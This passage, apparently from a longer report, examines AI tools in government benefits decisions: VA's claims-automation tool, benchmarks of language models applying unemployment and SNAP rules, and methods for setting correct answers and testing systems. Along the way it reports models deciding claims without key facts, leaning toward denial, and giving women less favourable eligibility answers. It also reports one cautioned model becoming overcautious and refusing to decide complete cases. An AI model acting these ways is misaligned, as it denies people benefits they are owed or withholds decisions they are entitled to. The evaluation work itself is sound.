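VA's largest experiment is in disability compensation, which went to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal 2025. Its main tool, Automated Decision Support, gathers evidence for the employee who decides the claim. If a Navy veteran's condition qualifies only because he served near a certain coast, the tool looks up when he served and whether his ship was within 12 nautical miles of that coast. It then shows the employee which requirements the record appears to meet. The War Horse reports that the tool also sorts through the veteran's file, produces a summary sheet, and now covers more than 170 of VA's diagnostic codes.

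Gathering evidence is a sensible target for AI. Paul Shute, a former director of VA's benefits automation, told The War Horse that making the decision is one of the quickest parts of a claim, and that most of the time goes to collecting and interpreting the information. Decisions have become much faster. VA officials gave their figures at a hearing covered in Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026), and NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* adds internal data. In the table, the backlog means claims that have waited more than 125 days, and a higher-level review is a second look at a decision the veteran disputes.

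| Measure | Earlier | Most recent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average days per claim | 141 (January 2025) | 77 (mid-2026) | Government Executive; U.S. Medicine |
| Backlog | Over 400,000 (March 2024) | About 70,000 (mid-2026) | NOTUS |
| Medical issues decided correctly | 97% (spring 2022), then 90% (late in the Biden administration) | 94% (spring 2026) | The War Horse |
| Claims with no error | 79% (2024) | 83% (mid-2026) | NOTUS |
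| Share of claims denied | 35% (fiscal 2024) | 39% (late 2025) | NOTUS |
| Higher-level reviews pending | (January 2025) | Twice as many (mid-2026) | NOTUS |

VA prefers to quote the 94%, which is accuracy per issue, and its critics prefer the 83%, which is accuracy per claim. Both can be right, because a veteran often claims for several conditions at once. If VA decides each issue correctly 94% of the time and errors are independent, a claim with three issues has a 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 83% chance of containing no error. The per-issue figure is more useful for finding which issues go wrong. The per-claim figure is closer to the risk a veteran faces, though it counts a claim with one mistake as entirely wrong.

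Some of the doubling in pending reviews could have happened without any fall in the quality of decisions. The number pending depends on how many decisions VA issues and how fast it finishes reviews, as well as on how many decisions are wrong. VA was issuing record numbers of decisions, and one of its senior officials told Congress that the share veterans appeal had stayed at about 11%.

VA completed nearly 30,000 more claims in the last three months of 2025 than in the same months of 2023 but granted 9,000 fewer. The higher denial rate deserves an explanation, but it isn't an error rate either, since the mix of claims may have changed. VA says in Air Force Times' *VA claims backlog drops below 70,000 for first time in six years* that its approval rate of 60% is in line with the past ten years.

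Employees have reported faults in the software. Jason Anderson, who rated claims for VA until May 2025, called Automated Decision Support "hit or miss". It let him process more claims, but he often had to find evidence it had missed or correct a mistake. VA employees also said that an automated tool for reviewing claims makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits (Hogan, 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*). Representative Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat, has passed on similar complaints from employees about incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

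VA answers that the tool makes no decisions and will not deny a claim, that employees can look for anything it misses, and that the department updates it every six to eight weeks. VA also cites rising accuracy figures. In July 2026 an official told Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim. The inspector general's findings about death benefits don't contradict this, because death benefits are a separate program.

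### Did the software cause the errors?

Automation plainly caused some of the mistakes in the death-benefit program, since no employee took part in the decisions. For disability claims, the evidence that the tool has caused mistakes is strongest for its early years. The inspector general reviewed it while VA was testing it on high blood pressure claims, and *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023) reports errors in 27% of those claims. The tool counted duplicate evidence and missed relevant records. VA replied that the system was still at an early stage and had handled less than 8% of blood pressure claims nationwide. VA has since changed the tool, and The War Horse reports that the inspector general approved its progress in December 2025.

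By VA's measure, accuracy fell after spring 2022, when the department was hiring thousands of inexperienced processors to handle claims under the PACT Act. It recovered as those employees gained experience and while VA was extending the tool to more conditions. This timing suggests that training was the main cause of the earlier decline, and it doesn't fit the idea that automation has made accuracy worse overall.

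However, VA's measure may be too lenient. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs audits and evaluations for the inspector general, told NOTUS that VA uses a limited checklist and that her auditors find a higher error rate. A checklist that is equally lenient every year could still show whether the error rate was rising or falling, unless employees under pressure had learned to satisfy the checklist while neglecting everything else.

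VA employees are under a lot of pressure to work quickly. Those who miss their production targets, or who spend less than 80% of their working hours on cases, can eventually lose their jobs. VA has lost 2,400 claims processors under the Trump administration and has required up to 25 hours of overtime a month. About 97% of attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals said new quotas made errors more likely, in a survey commissioned by their union. The union has an interest in that result, and these attorneys decide appeals, not first claims. But Van Haeren, who has no such interest, also said the agency is so focused on production that quality suffers.

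Large-scale mistakes also happen without AI. An employee in Philadelphia was alleged to have approved hundreds of decisions a day without the required review, and VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) attributes the problem to weak supervision.

Software and speed targets may also combine to cause errors. The tool's summary sheet includes a notice that the tool doesn't check every source of medical information and that employees remain responsible for reviewing the evidence, according to VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023). Suppose the tool leaves out a doctor's letter from page 900 of a file. An employee with enough time may find the letter, while one who is behind on her quota may rely on the summary and deny the claim. The tool could also prevent an error that the quota would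 have caused, by finding a letter that a hurried employee would have missed.

Haste and inexperience are better supported than software as explanations for errors in disability claims, but nobody has published a measurement of the software's share. It is also unclear how much the software contributed to the gains. VA had reduced its backlog below 70,000 by February 2020, before it had this tool, and the recent reduction began under the Biden administration as newly hired staff finished their training.

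VA could settle much of this with data it already has, because it extended the tool to different conditions at different times. It could measure how much speed and accuracy changed after the tool began covering a condition such as asthma, then subtract the change over the same months for conditions the tool didn't yet cover. New quotas and overtime rules would affect both groups, so most of their effect would cancel out. To measure accuracy, the inspector general's auditors would need to check a random sample of denials and grants from each group against their fuller standard.

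## Can language models apply eligibility rules correctly?

VA says its disability tool gathers evidence and leaves the decision to an employee. Researchers have also tested language models that decide cases themselves from written facts. Models from late 2025 were usually right when the case included every fact they needed, but they usually still made a decision when a decisive fact was missing.

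### The Colorado unemployment benchmark

In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) from Colorado's unemployment law. Many of its 250 questions describe a worker's situation, such as why she quit or was fired, and ask whether she qualifies for benefits. The state's labor department gave the researchers access to the internal guides it uses to train adjudicators. In 56% of the questions, the researchers deliberately left out one to four decisive facts. The right answer to those questions is "inconclusive", because a competent adjudicator would ask for more information.

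The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents. Search software gave each system the same law and guidance. The table shows how often each system was right, and the results for SPEC, a method the researchers designed to fix the problem.

| System | Complete cases | Incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
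| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to watch for missing facts | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3, told to watch for missing facts | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2, told to watch for missing facts | 68% | 90% |
| SPEC (using Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 89% | 89% |

Cases with only one fact missing were especially hard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM recognized 7% of them as incomplete. GPT 5.2 did much better when four facts were missing, recognizing 70% of those cases as incomplete.

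Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to err against the claimant. It called the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. Some of these claimants might have turned out not to qualify, so not all 94 would necessarily be wrongful denials.

The ordinary instructions probably caused part of the problem, because they called for a "clear determination" and didn't mention that the model could decline to give one. The second instructions told models to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing and to list the facts they needed. All three models that got these instructions improved on incomplete cases, but GPT 5.2 became too cautious, and its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. An agency using it this way would send needless questions to people whose claims were ready to decide.

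### How SPEC looks for missing facts

SPEC stands for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists. It uses an ordinary language model but makes it work in steps:

1. The system finds the passages of law and guidance that apply to the claim and keeps their exact wording.
2. The model lists everything the law requires, along with relevant court rulings and other considerations from the guidance. It doesn't assess the claim yet.
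3. The model compares each item on the list with the stated facts. It either quotes the fact that satisfies the item or marks the item as unaddressed, then judges whether that gap could change the outcome. If the worker and the employer disagree about a decisive fact, that counts as a gap too.
4. The model reviews this work in a separate pass and can overrule it.
5. If no decisive gap remains, the system decides the claim. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts that the adjudicator should ask for.

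In one example, an employer permanently cuts a worker's pay from $35 an hour to $25, citing its budget, and she quits within a week. Similar jobs in the area pay $32 to $38. Her pay fell by 29%, to $7 below the bottom of the local range, but that alone is not enough to approve her claim. Colorado's rules require that the cut was unreasonable, and that she objected to it and did not accept the new terms.

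The checklist would therefore contain those two requirements and the related considerations. To judge whether the cut was unreasonable, an adjudicator considers the state of the economy, the employer's finances, whether similar workers accepted the cut, and whether it applied only to her or to everyone in the same kind of job. The guidance also covers lost overtime, but that doesn't matter here because her basic hourly rate fell.

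Of these items, we know the size of the cut, the local wages and the employer's reason. Her quick departure suggests that she didn't accept the new pay, but we don't know whether she objected before leaving. We also don't know whether her coworkers took the same cut. An adjudicator might find the cut reasonable if they all did and the company was close to failing, but probably wouldn't if the employer singled her out.

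Under SPEC's rules, the claim isn't ready to decide. The system should tell the adjudicator to ask whether the claimant objected and who else had their pay cut. Even with those answers, someone would have to judge whether the cut was unreasonable.

### Why a checklist works better than a warning

A model told only to be careful has to work out all at once which facts the law requires, whether the case contains them, and what the answer is. Colorado's guides list many considerations that matter only in some claims, so a model looking for missing facts can nearly always find one. If it treats every missing fact as decisive, it will refuse to decide clear cases. SPEC makes the model judge separately whether each missing fact matters.

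Two further experiments fit this explanation. Afane and colleagues took five standard techniques for improving a model's reasoning and added instructions to look for gaps. These versions got 84% to 96% of incomplete cases right but only 50% to 74% of complete ones. When the researchers removed SPEC's separate review, its accuracy on incomplete cases fell from 89% to 70%.

SPEC's improvement on incomplete cases is far too large to be due to chance. On complete cases, its 89% is practically the same as the 90% that Gemini 3 and NotebookLM scored, because the margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

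Afane and colleagues expect SPEC's advantage to be even greater in practice, because adjudicators in a separate Colorado trial sought more facts in 87% of claims. That is true compared with models that got ordinary instructions, but not compared with the cautious version of GPT 5.2. If 87% of cases were incomplete, SPEC would be right 89% of the time and cautious GPT 5.2 87%. A program that always asked for more facts, and so never decided a claim, would also score 87%. An agency should therefore report accuracy on complete and incomplete cases separately.

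The benchmark's cases are also tidier than real ones. Afane and colleagues made the incomplete cases by removing facts, but a real file may contain vague statements, conflicting accounts or facts whose relevance is disputed. They designed both the questions and SPEC, so real claims from another state would be a harder test.

Newer versions have since replaced the Claude, Gemini and GPT models in this test. The project's public repository lists no results for newer models. Afane and colleagues have published the questions and code, so others can test these models, but Colorado's internal guides remain private.

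### Questions about food aid

Other benchmarks measure how well models answer questions from the public. Ponak's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes a pilot with 30 expert-checked questions about SNAP, on topics such as income, work requirements and immigration status. The pilot compared models' answers with ground truth from federal rules and state guidance, and scored them for accuracy, adherence to policy, completeness, safety and tone.

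GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small models, generally did well on basic questions about income limits and simple households. They had more trouble with the 2025 changes to federal law, differences between states, and families whose members had different immigration statuses. GPT-4.1 Mini averaged about 40% accuracy without policy documents. The test had only 30 questions, so that figure could easily be off by 15 points or more. All of these models are now old.

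Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) is much larger and includes newer models. It has 459 SNAP scenarios covering all 50 states and two territories. For each scenario, SNAP experts reviewed a list of about seven points that a reliable answer should cover. One language model plays the client, the model being tested gives advice, and a third model grades the advice against the list.

On October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 76.93%, and Claude Fable 5.1 was second with 74.90%. These scores are the share of points covered, not the share of questions answered correctly. In June, Vals AI mistakenly described a score of 71.7% as giving incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time. A missed point might be a wrong deadline or just a useful detail left out. Still, the best model missed one or two of the seven points in an average answer, which is too many for someone relying on the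 advice to keep her benefits.

In a check of 124 graded points, the grading model's judgments matched those of experts 80.6% of the time. A lead of two percentage points therefore doesn't show that one model gives better advice than another.

Letting models ask follow-up questions helped here too, raising their average score by about 24.5 points, while web search alone added only about 4.5. Follow-up questions added only about 7.6 points in the June version of the test, where models scored much higher without them and so had less to gain.

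Vals AI found that models did poorly on office-specific procedures, which agencies often don't publish. A state could give a model its own manuals, so it might get better results than the benchmark shows. But the systems in the Colorado test had the state's guidance and still decided cases too early.

Vals AI has kept testing newer models on the current version of the benchmark. The best score rose from 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 in the original study to 76.93% for Claude Opus 5. But newer models didn't always do better. GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%, below GPT 5.5's 60.9%, so an agency should repeat its tests before switching to a new model.

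Guarino's *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions* compares successive generations of models over a longer period, but on only one question, whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could get SNAP. Older models answered that they probably could not. The best models of 2025 did better, correctly explaining that it depends on the state, because 37 states and Washington, D.C., had no asset limit.

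A multiple-choice test can be graded without a model. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) wrote one with 770 questions for an experiment on how a chatbot's suggestions affect caseworkers. Gosciak and Giannella report in *SNAP scenarios* that SNAP quality control auditors picked realistic questions from more than 3,400 candidates, and that at least two auditors reviewed every answer. However, the answer choices may point a model to possibilities it would have missed in a real case.

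### Ranking homeless households

Some programs can't help everyone who qualifies, so officials have to decide who comes first. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could do this using the intake questionnaires of 1,584 homeless households in St. Louis. The models repeatedly chose which of two households should get priority, and the researchers combined these choices into rankings. To keep the records confidential, the researchers ran two small models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, on their own computers.

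Each model ranked the same households twice. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean they were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, so a household's place in line depended heavily on which run the agency used.

They also compared the rankings with two official vulnerability scores and found correlations ranging from about −0.20 to 0.22. They then checked which rankings best predicted who had received intensive housing help. Among single adults, one official score ranked a person who got that help above a person who didn't 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama's rankings. For families and young people, neither the official scores nor the models did much better than chance.

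This is weak evidence about whether models can apply rules, because the instructions mentioned household need but left out the official scoring rules. The official scores aren't reliable ground truth either, since critics say they are biased against some groups. Caseworkers' choices also depended partly on which housing was available.

In a separate test, Pokharel and colleagues gave eight other models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, ten published pairs of households and compared their choices with those laypeople had made in an earlier experiment. These models were fairly consistent when they saw the same pair again, and overall they chose much as the laypeople had. The unstable rankings may therefore be partly a weakness of small models. All the models in both tests are now old, but running the same case twice is still an easy and useful check on any system.

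### The same question from different people

An answer can also change because of who seems to be asking. For *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) wrote 100 questions about 50 US government benefits. Each question included the facts needed to answer it, and the right answer was yes for half and no for half. The researchers placed each question after thousands of real conversations between users and chatbots, then compared the answers by the user's gender, ethnicity and other characteristics.

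In tests, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, which newer models have since overtaken, were both less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified than to tell men, even though gender had no bearing on eligibility. The average difference was roughly one percentage point when the model was otherwise equally likely to answer yes or no. Even so, an agency that decides a million claims could treat thousands of people differently.

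The benefits question had the same wording each time, and only the earlier conversation varied. Some people may have stated their gender outright, so the effect may come from what they said as well as how they wrote. The experiment also didn't test what happens when applicants describe their own circumstances in different words. An agency could test that by having several people, including some who write in a second language, describe the same facts and checking whether the system's answer changes.

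### Turning policy into code

Another option is to use the model once, to translate the policy into code. Experts then inspect and correct the code, which applies the same rules to every case. How an applicant writes can't affect the result unless a model also extracts the facts from her account.

A language model can misstate eligibility rules even when it is given the right manual. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports experiments that Georgetown University researchers ran with GPT-4o in 2024 and early 2025. In one, they supplied Georgia's SNAP manual and asked who qualifies. GPT-4o listed an age of 53 to 59 among the criteria, apparently confusing a detail of the work rules with a requirement of the whole program.

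GPT-4o did better when the researchers gave it a template with blanks to fill in, such as the income limit for each household size. It filled in almost every blank correctly when it could search the states' manuals, but from memory it got none of the income and asset limits right for Georgia, Pennsylvania or Texas. One of the few mistakes it made with the manuals was about how long Georgia approves benefits before a household must renew. The relevant passage was missing from the documents, and the model gave an answer instead of reporting the gap, as in the Colorado test.

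Writing the whole program was harder. The researchers gave GPT-4o a passage from Georgia's manual and had it write code to decide whether a SNAP applicant must register for work. They tried three approaches:

- With simple instructions, the code ran but was unstable. For example, one rule for 16- and 17-year-olds used their school status, which the program never asked for, so it crashed.
- With detailed instructions, the code was better organized and partly correct, but it still needed work from a programmer. This was the most successful approach.
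- When GPT-4o first summarized the policy, then outlined the program and finally wrote the code, the result didn't run. Each step lost details. The outline exempted all caregivers, for instance, without checking whether they cared for a young child or someone incapacitated.

Splitting the work into steps helped SPEC but worsened results in the Georgia experiment, probably because each step there relied on the previous step's output, so later steps couldn't recover a detail lost early. SPEC's later steps still work from the original facts, and its review can correct earlier mistakes.

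GPT-4o is several generations old, and the crashes are weak evidence about current models, which write much better code. The caregiver mistake is more worrying because a program containing it could run without crashing and still wrongly exempt caregivers who should have registered. Reviewers therefore need to know the policy as well as the programming language.

Even correct code can't determine whether a pay cut was unreasonable unless someone replaces that judgment with a fixed formula, which would change the policy. For a disputed claim, an agency could use code to check past earnings, use a method such as SPEC to find missing facts, and leave the judgment about the pay cut to an adjudicator.

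The code also has to change when the law does. The Georgetown researchers had no standard set of expert-written test cases, which limited how well they could check their programs. An agency that built such a set could run every new version of its code on the same cases and have a policy expert review each answer that changed.

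## What counts as the correct decision?

A set of test cases is only as good as its answers. For past cases, an agency can take the answers from the original decisions, quality control findings, appeals, a panel of experts, or what later happened to the applicants, but these sources often conflict.

| Source | What it measures | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decision | What the agency did | Almost nothing | Includes the agency's mistakes |
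| Quality control finding | Whether a reviewer found an error under the program's rules | One more review per sampled case | Lenient rules hide errors |
| Appeal | Whether a higher official or court upheld the decision | Little for the tester, but often years of waiting | Covers only people who appealed |
| Blind expert panel | What qualified people decide from the same file | Two or more expert reviews per case | Experts can share a mistake |
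| Later outcome | What happened to the applicant | Matching records, and waiting | Often doesn't answer the legal question |

### What each source leaves out

Original decisions are plentiful, but an agency's standards can shift. Immigration judges granted asylum in 5.5% of the cases they decided in June 2026, compared with more than half earlier in the Biden administration, according to *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) from TRAC, a nonprofit research project that analyzes government data. Many of the judges were new, but 130 had been deciding asylum cases since fiscal 2021. Three-quarters of them had become stricter, and their denial rates had risen by an average of 33 percentage points. Changes in policy and in the mix of cases may explain part of the change. Even so, a system that closely matches the decisions of 2021 could look far too lenient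 when scored against those of 2026.

Quality control findings, such as those in food aid, are usually better because someone has worked the case again. They still depend on what the program's rules allow reviewers to count as an error.

Appeals cover very few cases. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) estimated that out of every 100,000 disability compensation claims, veterans took about 3,700 to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals within VA, and about 300 to the court above it. Applicants also don't appeal when the agency wrongly gives them everything they asked for, so appeals reveal almost nothing about wrongful approvals.

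The people who appeal aren't typical, either. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) followed 2.2 million Social Security disability applications from 2005 and 2006. About 35% of the people whom examiners turned down at first never took their case to a judge. Three-quarters of the rest eventually got benefits. If everyone had appealed, the share of first denials eventually overturned would have been between 48%, if all those who gave up would have lost, and 84%, if they all would have won. Those who gave up probably had weaker cases on average, since examiners had rejected 35% of them for mild or temporary impairments, compared with 18% of the people who later won.

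Winning an appeal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong, because applicants can submit new evidence. Their health may also have worsened by then, because cases that reached a judge took an average of 811 days from the start.

Later outcomes often can't show whether a decision was correct, even though they seem more objective. Social Security, for example, could check whether the people it denied disability benefits went on to work. Maestas and colleagues found that about half of those finally denied had jobs a few years later, but they counted anyone who earned more than $1,000 in a year as employed, and many people with that little income couldn't support themselves. And someone without a job may be able to work but unable to find an employer. Approved applicants can lose their benefits if they earn too much, so nobody can observe how much they would have worked without them. Many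 other programs have no useful later outcome to check. What happens to a family next year, for example, won't show whether its income was below the food-aid limit last March.

### How often officials disagree

A panel of experts can answer the legal question directly, from the same file the adjudicator had. The difficulty is that qualified people disagree.

The best evidence of how much decisions depend on the examiner comes from offices that assign cases without regard to their content. In the Social Security disability program, a computer gave nearly every new claim to the next available examiner, so examiners in the same office should have received similar cases. Maestas and colleagues studied about 8,700 examiners, who approved 36% of claims at the first stage on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A fairly strict examiner might therefore approve 26% and a fairly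 lenient one 46%, though part of that spread comes from differences between offices. For an estimated 23% of applicants, the choice of first examiner determined whether they ever received benefits, even after appeals.

That 23% covers the whole range from the strictest examiners to the most lenient, so it isn't the chance that any two examiners would disagree. Approval rates can also hide disagreement, because two examiners who each approve 36% of claims may approve different people.

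The differences in asylum cases are much larger. In the six years to August 2025, one judge in San Francisco granted 4.8% of asylum claims and another granted 97.1%, according to TRAC. In 2007, denial rates in New York already ranged from 9.5% to 91.6%, TRAC reported. These rates don't adjust for applicants' nationalities or whether they had lawyers, and some judges get harder cases. But differences in caseloads seem unlikely to explain a gap of 92 percentage points in one court.

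At VA, two reviewers can reach different decisions on the same evidence. In 1997, staff reviewed about 50 cases in which the Board had granted benefits that a regional office had denied. They concluded that in most of these cases, the Board and the regional office had weighed the same evidence differently. Hennings reports in *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* that senior reviewers who took a second look at the same file granted 24.2% of veterans' requests in fiscal 2025. Veterans choose whether to ask for that review, so the figure doesn't apply to all denials.

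### The Board of Veterans' Appeals and its 94%

In 1998 the Board set up a program to check its decisions. It picked 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions at random and gave them to a team of full-time staff attorneys. If an attorney found a legal error, she wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went to the veteran. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and reduce remands, which are cases the court sends back for another decision.

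The Board chose the drafts for review at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been alike on average, and any later difference would be due to the review. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The researchers, including David Ames, who had run the review office, found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back. Their estimates were precise enough to detect a worthwhile benefit if there had been one.

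Meanwhile, the Board was telling Congress and the public that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. The figure for 2018 was 94%, although the Board had increased its output by 62% that year. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had called error-free, the court still sent back nearly three-quarters, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). In the same decisions, the reviewers found faulty reasoning only one-sixth as often as the court did, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, by two of the researchers.

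Veterans appeal only about 8% of the Board's decisions, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of all its decisions were defective. Suppose the reviewers pass 94 of 100 drafts. Veterans then appeal seven or eight of the 94, and the court sends back five or six. By the court's standard, at most about 88 of the 100 decisions were sound, and fewer were if any of the unappealed decisions had similar defects.

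Ho and colleagues conclude that the program probably failed by design, because its accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. Every error that reviewers recorded made the Board look worse. In 2002, GAO also recommended that the Board count only errors that would be expected to lead the court to reverse or remand a decision. The Board had been counting mistakes in format, such as bad grammar, and GAO pointed out that leaving these out would raise its accuracy from 87% to 92%. The recommendation was sensible, since a spelling mistake doesn't make a denial wrong, but it required reviewers to predict what the court would do, and they were very bad at it.

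The court's rulings aren't a perfect standard either. GAO told Congress in November 2023 that about three-quarters of the reasons for remand concerned inadequate explanations. *Misunderstanding Chenery* (Ridgway and Ames, 2018) argues that remands asking for fuller explanations are largely wasted effort. The Board says the court reverses outright only one or two dozen of its decisions a year. A veteran whose case is remanded may just get a better-written denial, and in 2002 the Board had no data on how many of these veterans eventually won. So neither the 94% nor the three-quarters figure measures how often the Board gave a veteran the wrong benefits.

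GAO's 2023 testimony also describes how the Board was still producing its accuracy rate. Reviewers could record only errors that were "undebatable", and a majority of the team and its chief had to agree. One official calculated the rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original data for fiscal 2019 and 2020, so GAO couldn't verify the rates for those years. The Board also didn't track whether judges corrected the errors reviewers found. From fiscal 2019 to 2022, the court sent back more than 80% of appealed cases at least in part.

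According to GAO, the Board has since fixed some of this. In December 2024 it adopted written procedures that require a second official to certify the calculation, and it now tracks whether judges agree to make corrections. It also renamed the accuracy rate the "quality assurance rate", which is a better name because the figure depends so much on the reviewers' rules. As of March 2025, GAO's recommendation to study whether judges decide cases consistently was still open, and the Board disagreed with it.

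### How wrong answers distort a score

Suppose an agency tests a system on 1,000 old files, each with only two possible answers. The system is right 95% of the time, the recorded decisions are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | Record right | Record wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| System wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

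The system matches the record when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured agreement is

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

A system that is right 95% of the time therefore scores 86%, and a perfect system would score 90%. A system that copied the records exactly, including their mistakes, would score 100% but be right only 90% of the time. An agency that chose the system with the highest score would buy the least accurate of the three. Predictive models pose this risk because they learn from old decisions.

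If the agency knows how accurate its records are, it can work backward. With a measured agreement of m and records that are right a share r of the time, the system's accuracy is

(m + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

For the example, that gives 0.76 / 0.80 = 95%. The formula fails if the errors aren't independent, and they often won't be, since a confusing file can mislead both an adjudicator and a machine. Without independence, a system that agrees 90% of the time with records that are 90% right could be right anywhere from 80% to 100% of the time. It is right 80% of the time if it repeats every mistake in the records and adds as many of its own, and 100% of the time if every disagreement is a mistake in the records.

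Wrong answers can distort the separate error rates even more. In the earlier example, an agency decided 10,000 applications and denied 3,400 people, including 700 who qualified. A perfect system would approve those 700, but a test against the old decisions would count them all as wrongful approvals. The system's wrongful approval rate would appear to be 20.6% (700 of 3,400), and a budget office might reject it because it seemed to waste public money.

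Rechecking the files where the system and the records disagree would fix much of this with modest effort. They disagree on 140 of the 1,000 files in the table, and the system is right in 95 of those. Experts who reviewed only those 140 files would find nearly all the mistakes in the records. They would miss the five files where both are wrong, and there could be many more such files if the system was trained on the records. The agency should therefore also recheck a random sample of the files where the two agree.

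### Is discretion error or judgment?

Some disagreements remain even when nobody has made a mistake. GAO's 2002 report includes an example from the Board about a veteran who files a claim in 1999 for a back injury. He never saw a doctor about it during his service, and he dates the injury to 1951 in one statement and 1953 in another. One adjudicator may find him less believable because of the discrepancy, while another may consider it trivial after more than 45 years. VA tells its quality reviewers not to record an error in such cases.

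The Board defended this kind of variation in its 2023 reply to GAO, arguing that judges must be free from pressure and that there "will be and should be variance" in how they apply the law to individual facts. Legislatures often leave room for judgment because they can't list every situation in advance. An agency that treated every departure from the majority view as an error would take away a choice that the law gives to the adjudicator.

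But the Board's reply mostly concerns cases with different facts, while the veteran with the bad back could win or lose on the same facts, depending on who gets his file. GAO accepts that variation doesn't prove that decisions are bad. It argues that large differences may show that some judges misunderstand the law, and that studying these differences wouldn't force any judge to change a decision. Social Security has used such studies to learn whether an error was one judge's habit or common among judges.

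When reviewers disagree, an agency can often distinguish judgment from error by asking them to justify each answer from the law and the file. If they can justify both answers, the disagreement is one of judgment. If one answer relies on a repealed rule or overlooks a document, that answer is an error. Judgment is also a weak justification when the same adjudicator would decide the same file differently a month later.

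Software makes the issue more pressing because one system may decide all such cases the same way. The result would then no longer depend on which official handled the case. But a system that always held the mismatched dates against the veteran would turn a choice that the law leaves open into a general policy, and an official with the authority to set that policy should be the one to choose it.

### A sound way to vet the answers

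GAO suggested in 2002 that VA send the same hypothetical claims to several adjudicators and compare their decisions. An agency can do much the same with real files:

1. Draw a random sample of approvals and denials, restore each file to what the adjudicator had on the day of the decision, and remove the decision itself.
2. Give each file to two qualified reviewers, who work separately and see neither each other's answers nor the software's. Each writes down the answer, the rule behind it, and whether the opposite answer would also be lawful.
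3. Send disagreements to a third reviewer, who decides the file before seeing the first two answers and then explains the difference.
4. Label each case "qualifies", "does not qualify", "more than one lawful answer" or "not enough information".
5. Publish how often the first two reviewers agreed before the third one stepped in.

For cases with one right answer, suppose each reviewer is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. In 1,000 files, the first two reviewers will both be right in 810, both be wrong in 10 and disagree in 180. The third reviewer will get 18 of those 180 wrong. That leaves 28 wrong answers, compared with 100 from a single reviewer, and takes 2,180 reviews. The system that is right 95% of the time would score about 92.5% against these answers, compared with 86% against a single reviewer's. The gain will be smaller if the reviewers share a mistaken belief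 about the law, perhaps because they took the same training course. An outside lawyer would help to catch this by checking some of the files they agree on.

An agreement rate is hard to interpret on its own because two reviewers can agree often by chance. If each reviewer approved 90% of files at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A reported agreement of 91% is therefore only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa measures this on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so here it is 0.5.

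When a case has more than one lawful answer, the test should count any lawful answer as correct but report these cases separately, along with how often the system approved them. If adjudicators had denied half of these cases and the system denied nearly all of them, using the system would make the program stricter even though the test would record no errors on these cases.

This category is also easy to abuse, because a team that wanted a good score could call every embarrassing case debatable, much as the Board's reviewers could ignore any error that wasn't "undebatable". Reviewers should have to write a legal justification for each answer they accept, and the agency should report what share of cases they put in the category. The agency should also choose reviewers who don't answer to the office that bought the software.

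## How is a system tested on past cases?

Once reviewers have settled the correct answers for old files, an agency can run software on those files and count its mistakes before any applicant depends on it. The case for such a backtest rests on four premises, each of which is largely true but has a limit.

### Why test on old files?

An office with millions of past cases can learn a lot about common claims but very little about rare ones. Colorado's archive holds millions of disputed job separations, and Wisconsin gave a contractor nearly three million decisions from its unemployment program. But an office with three million files may have only forty about workers who quit over unsafe fishing equipment.

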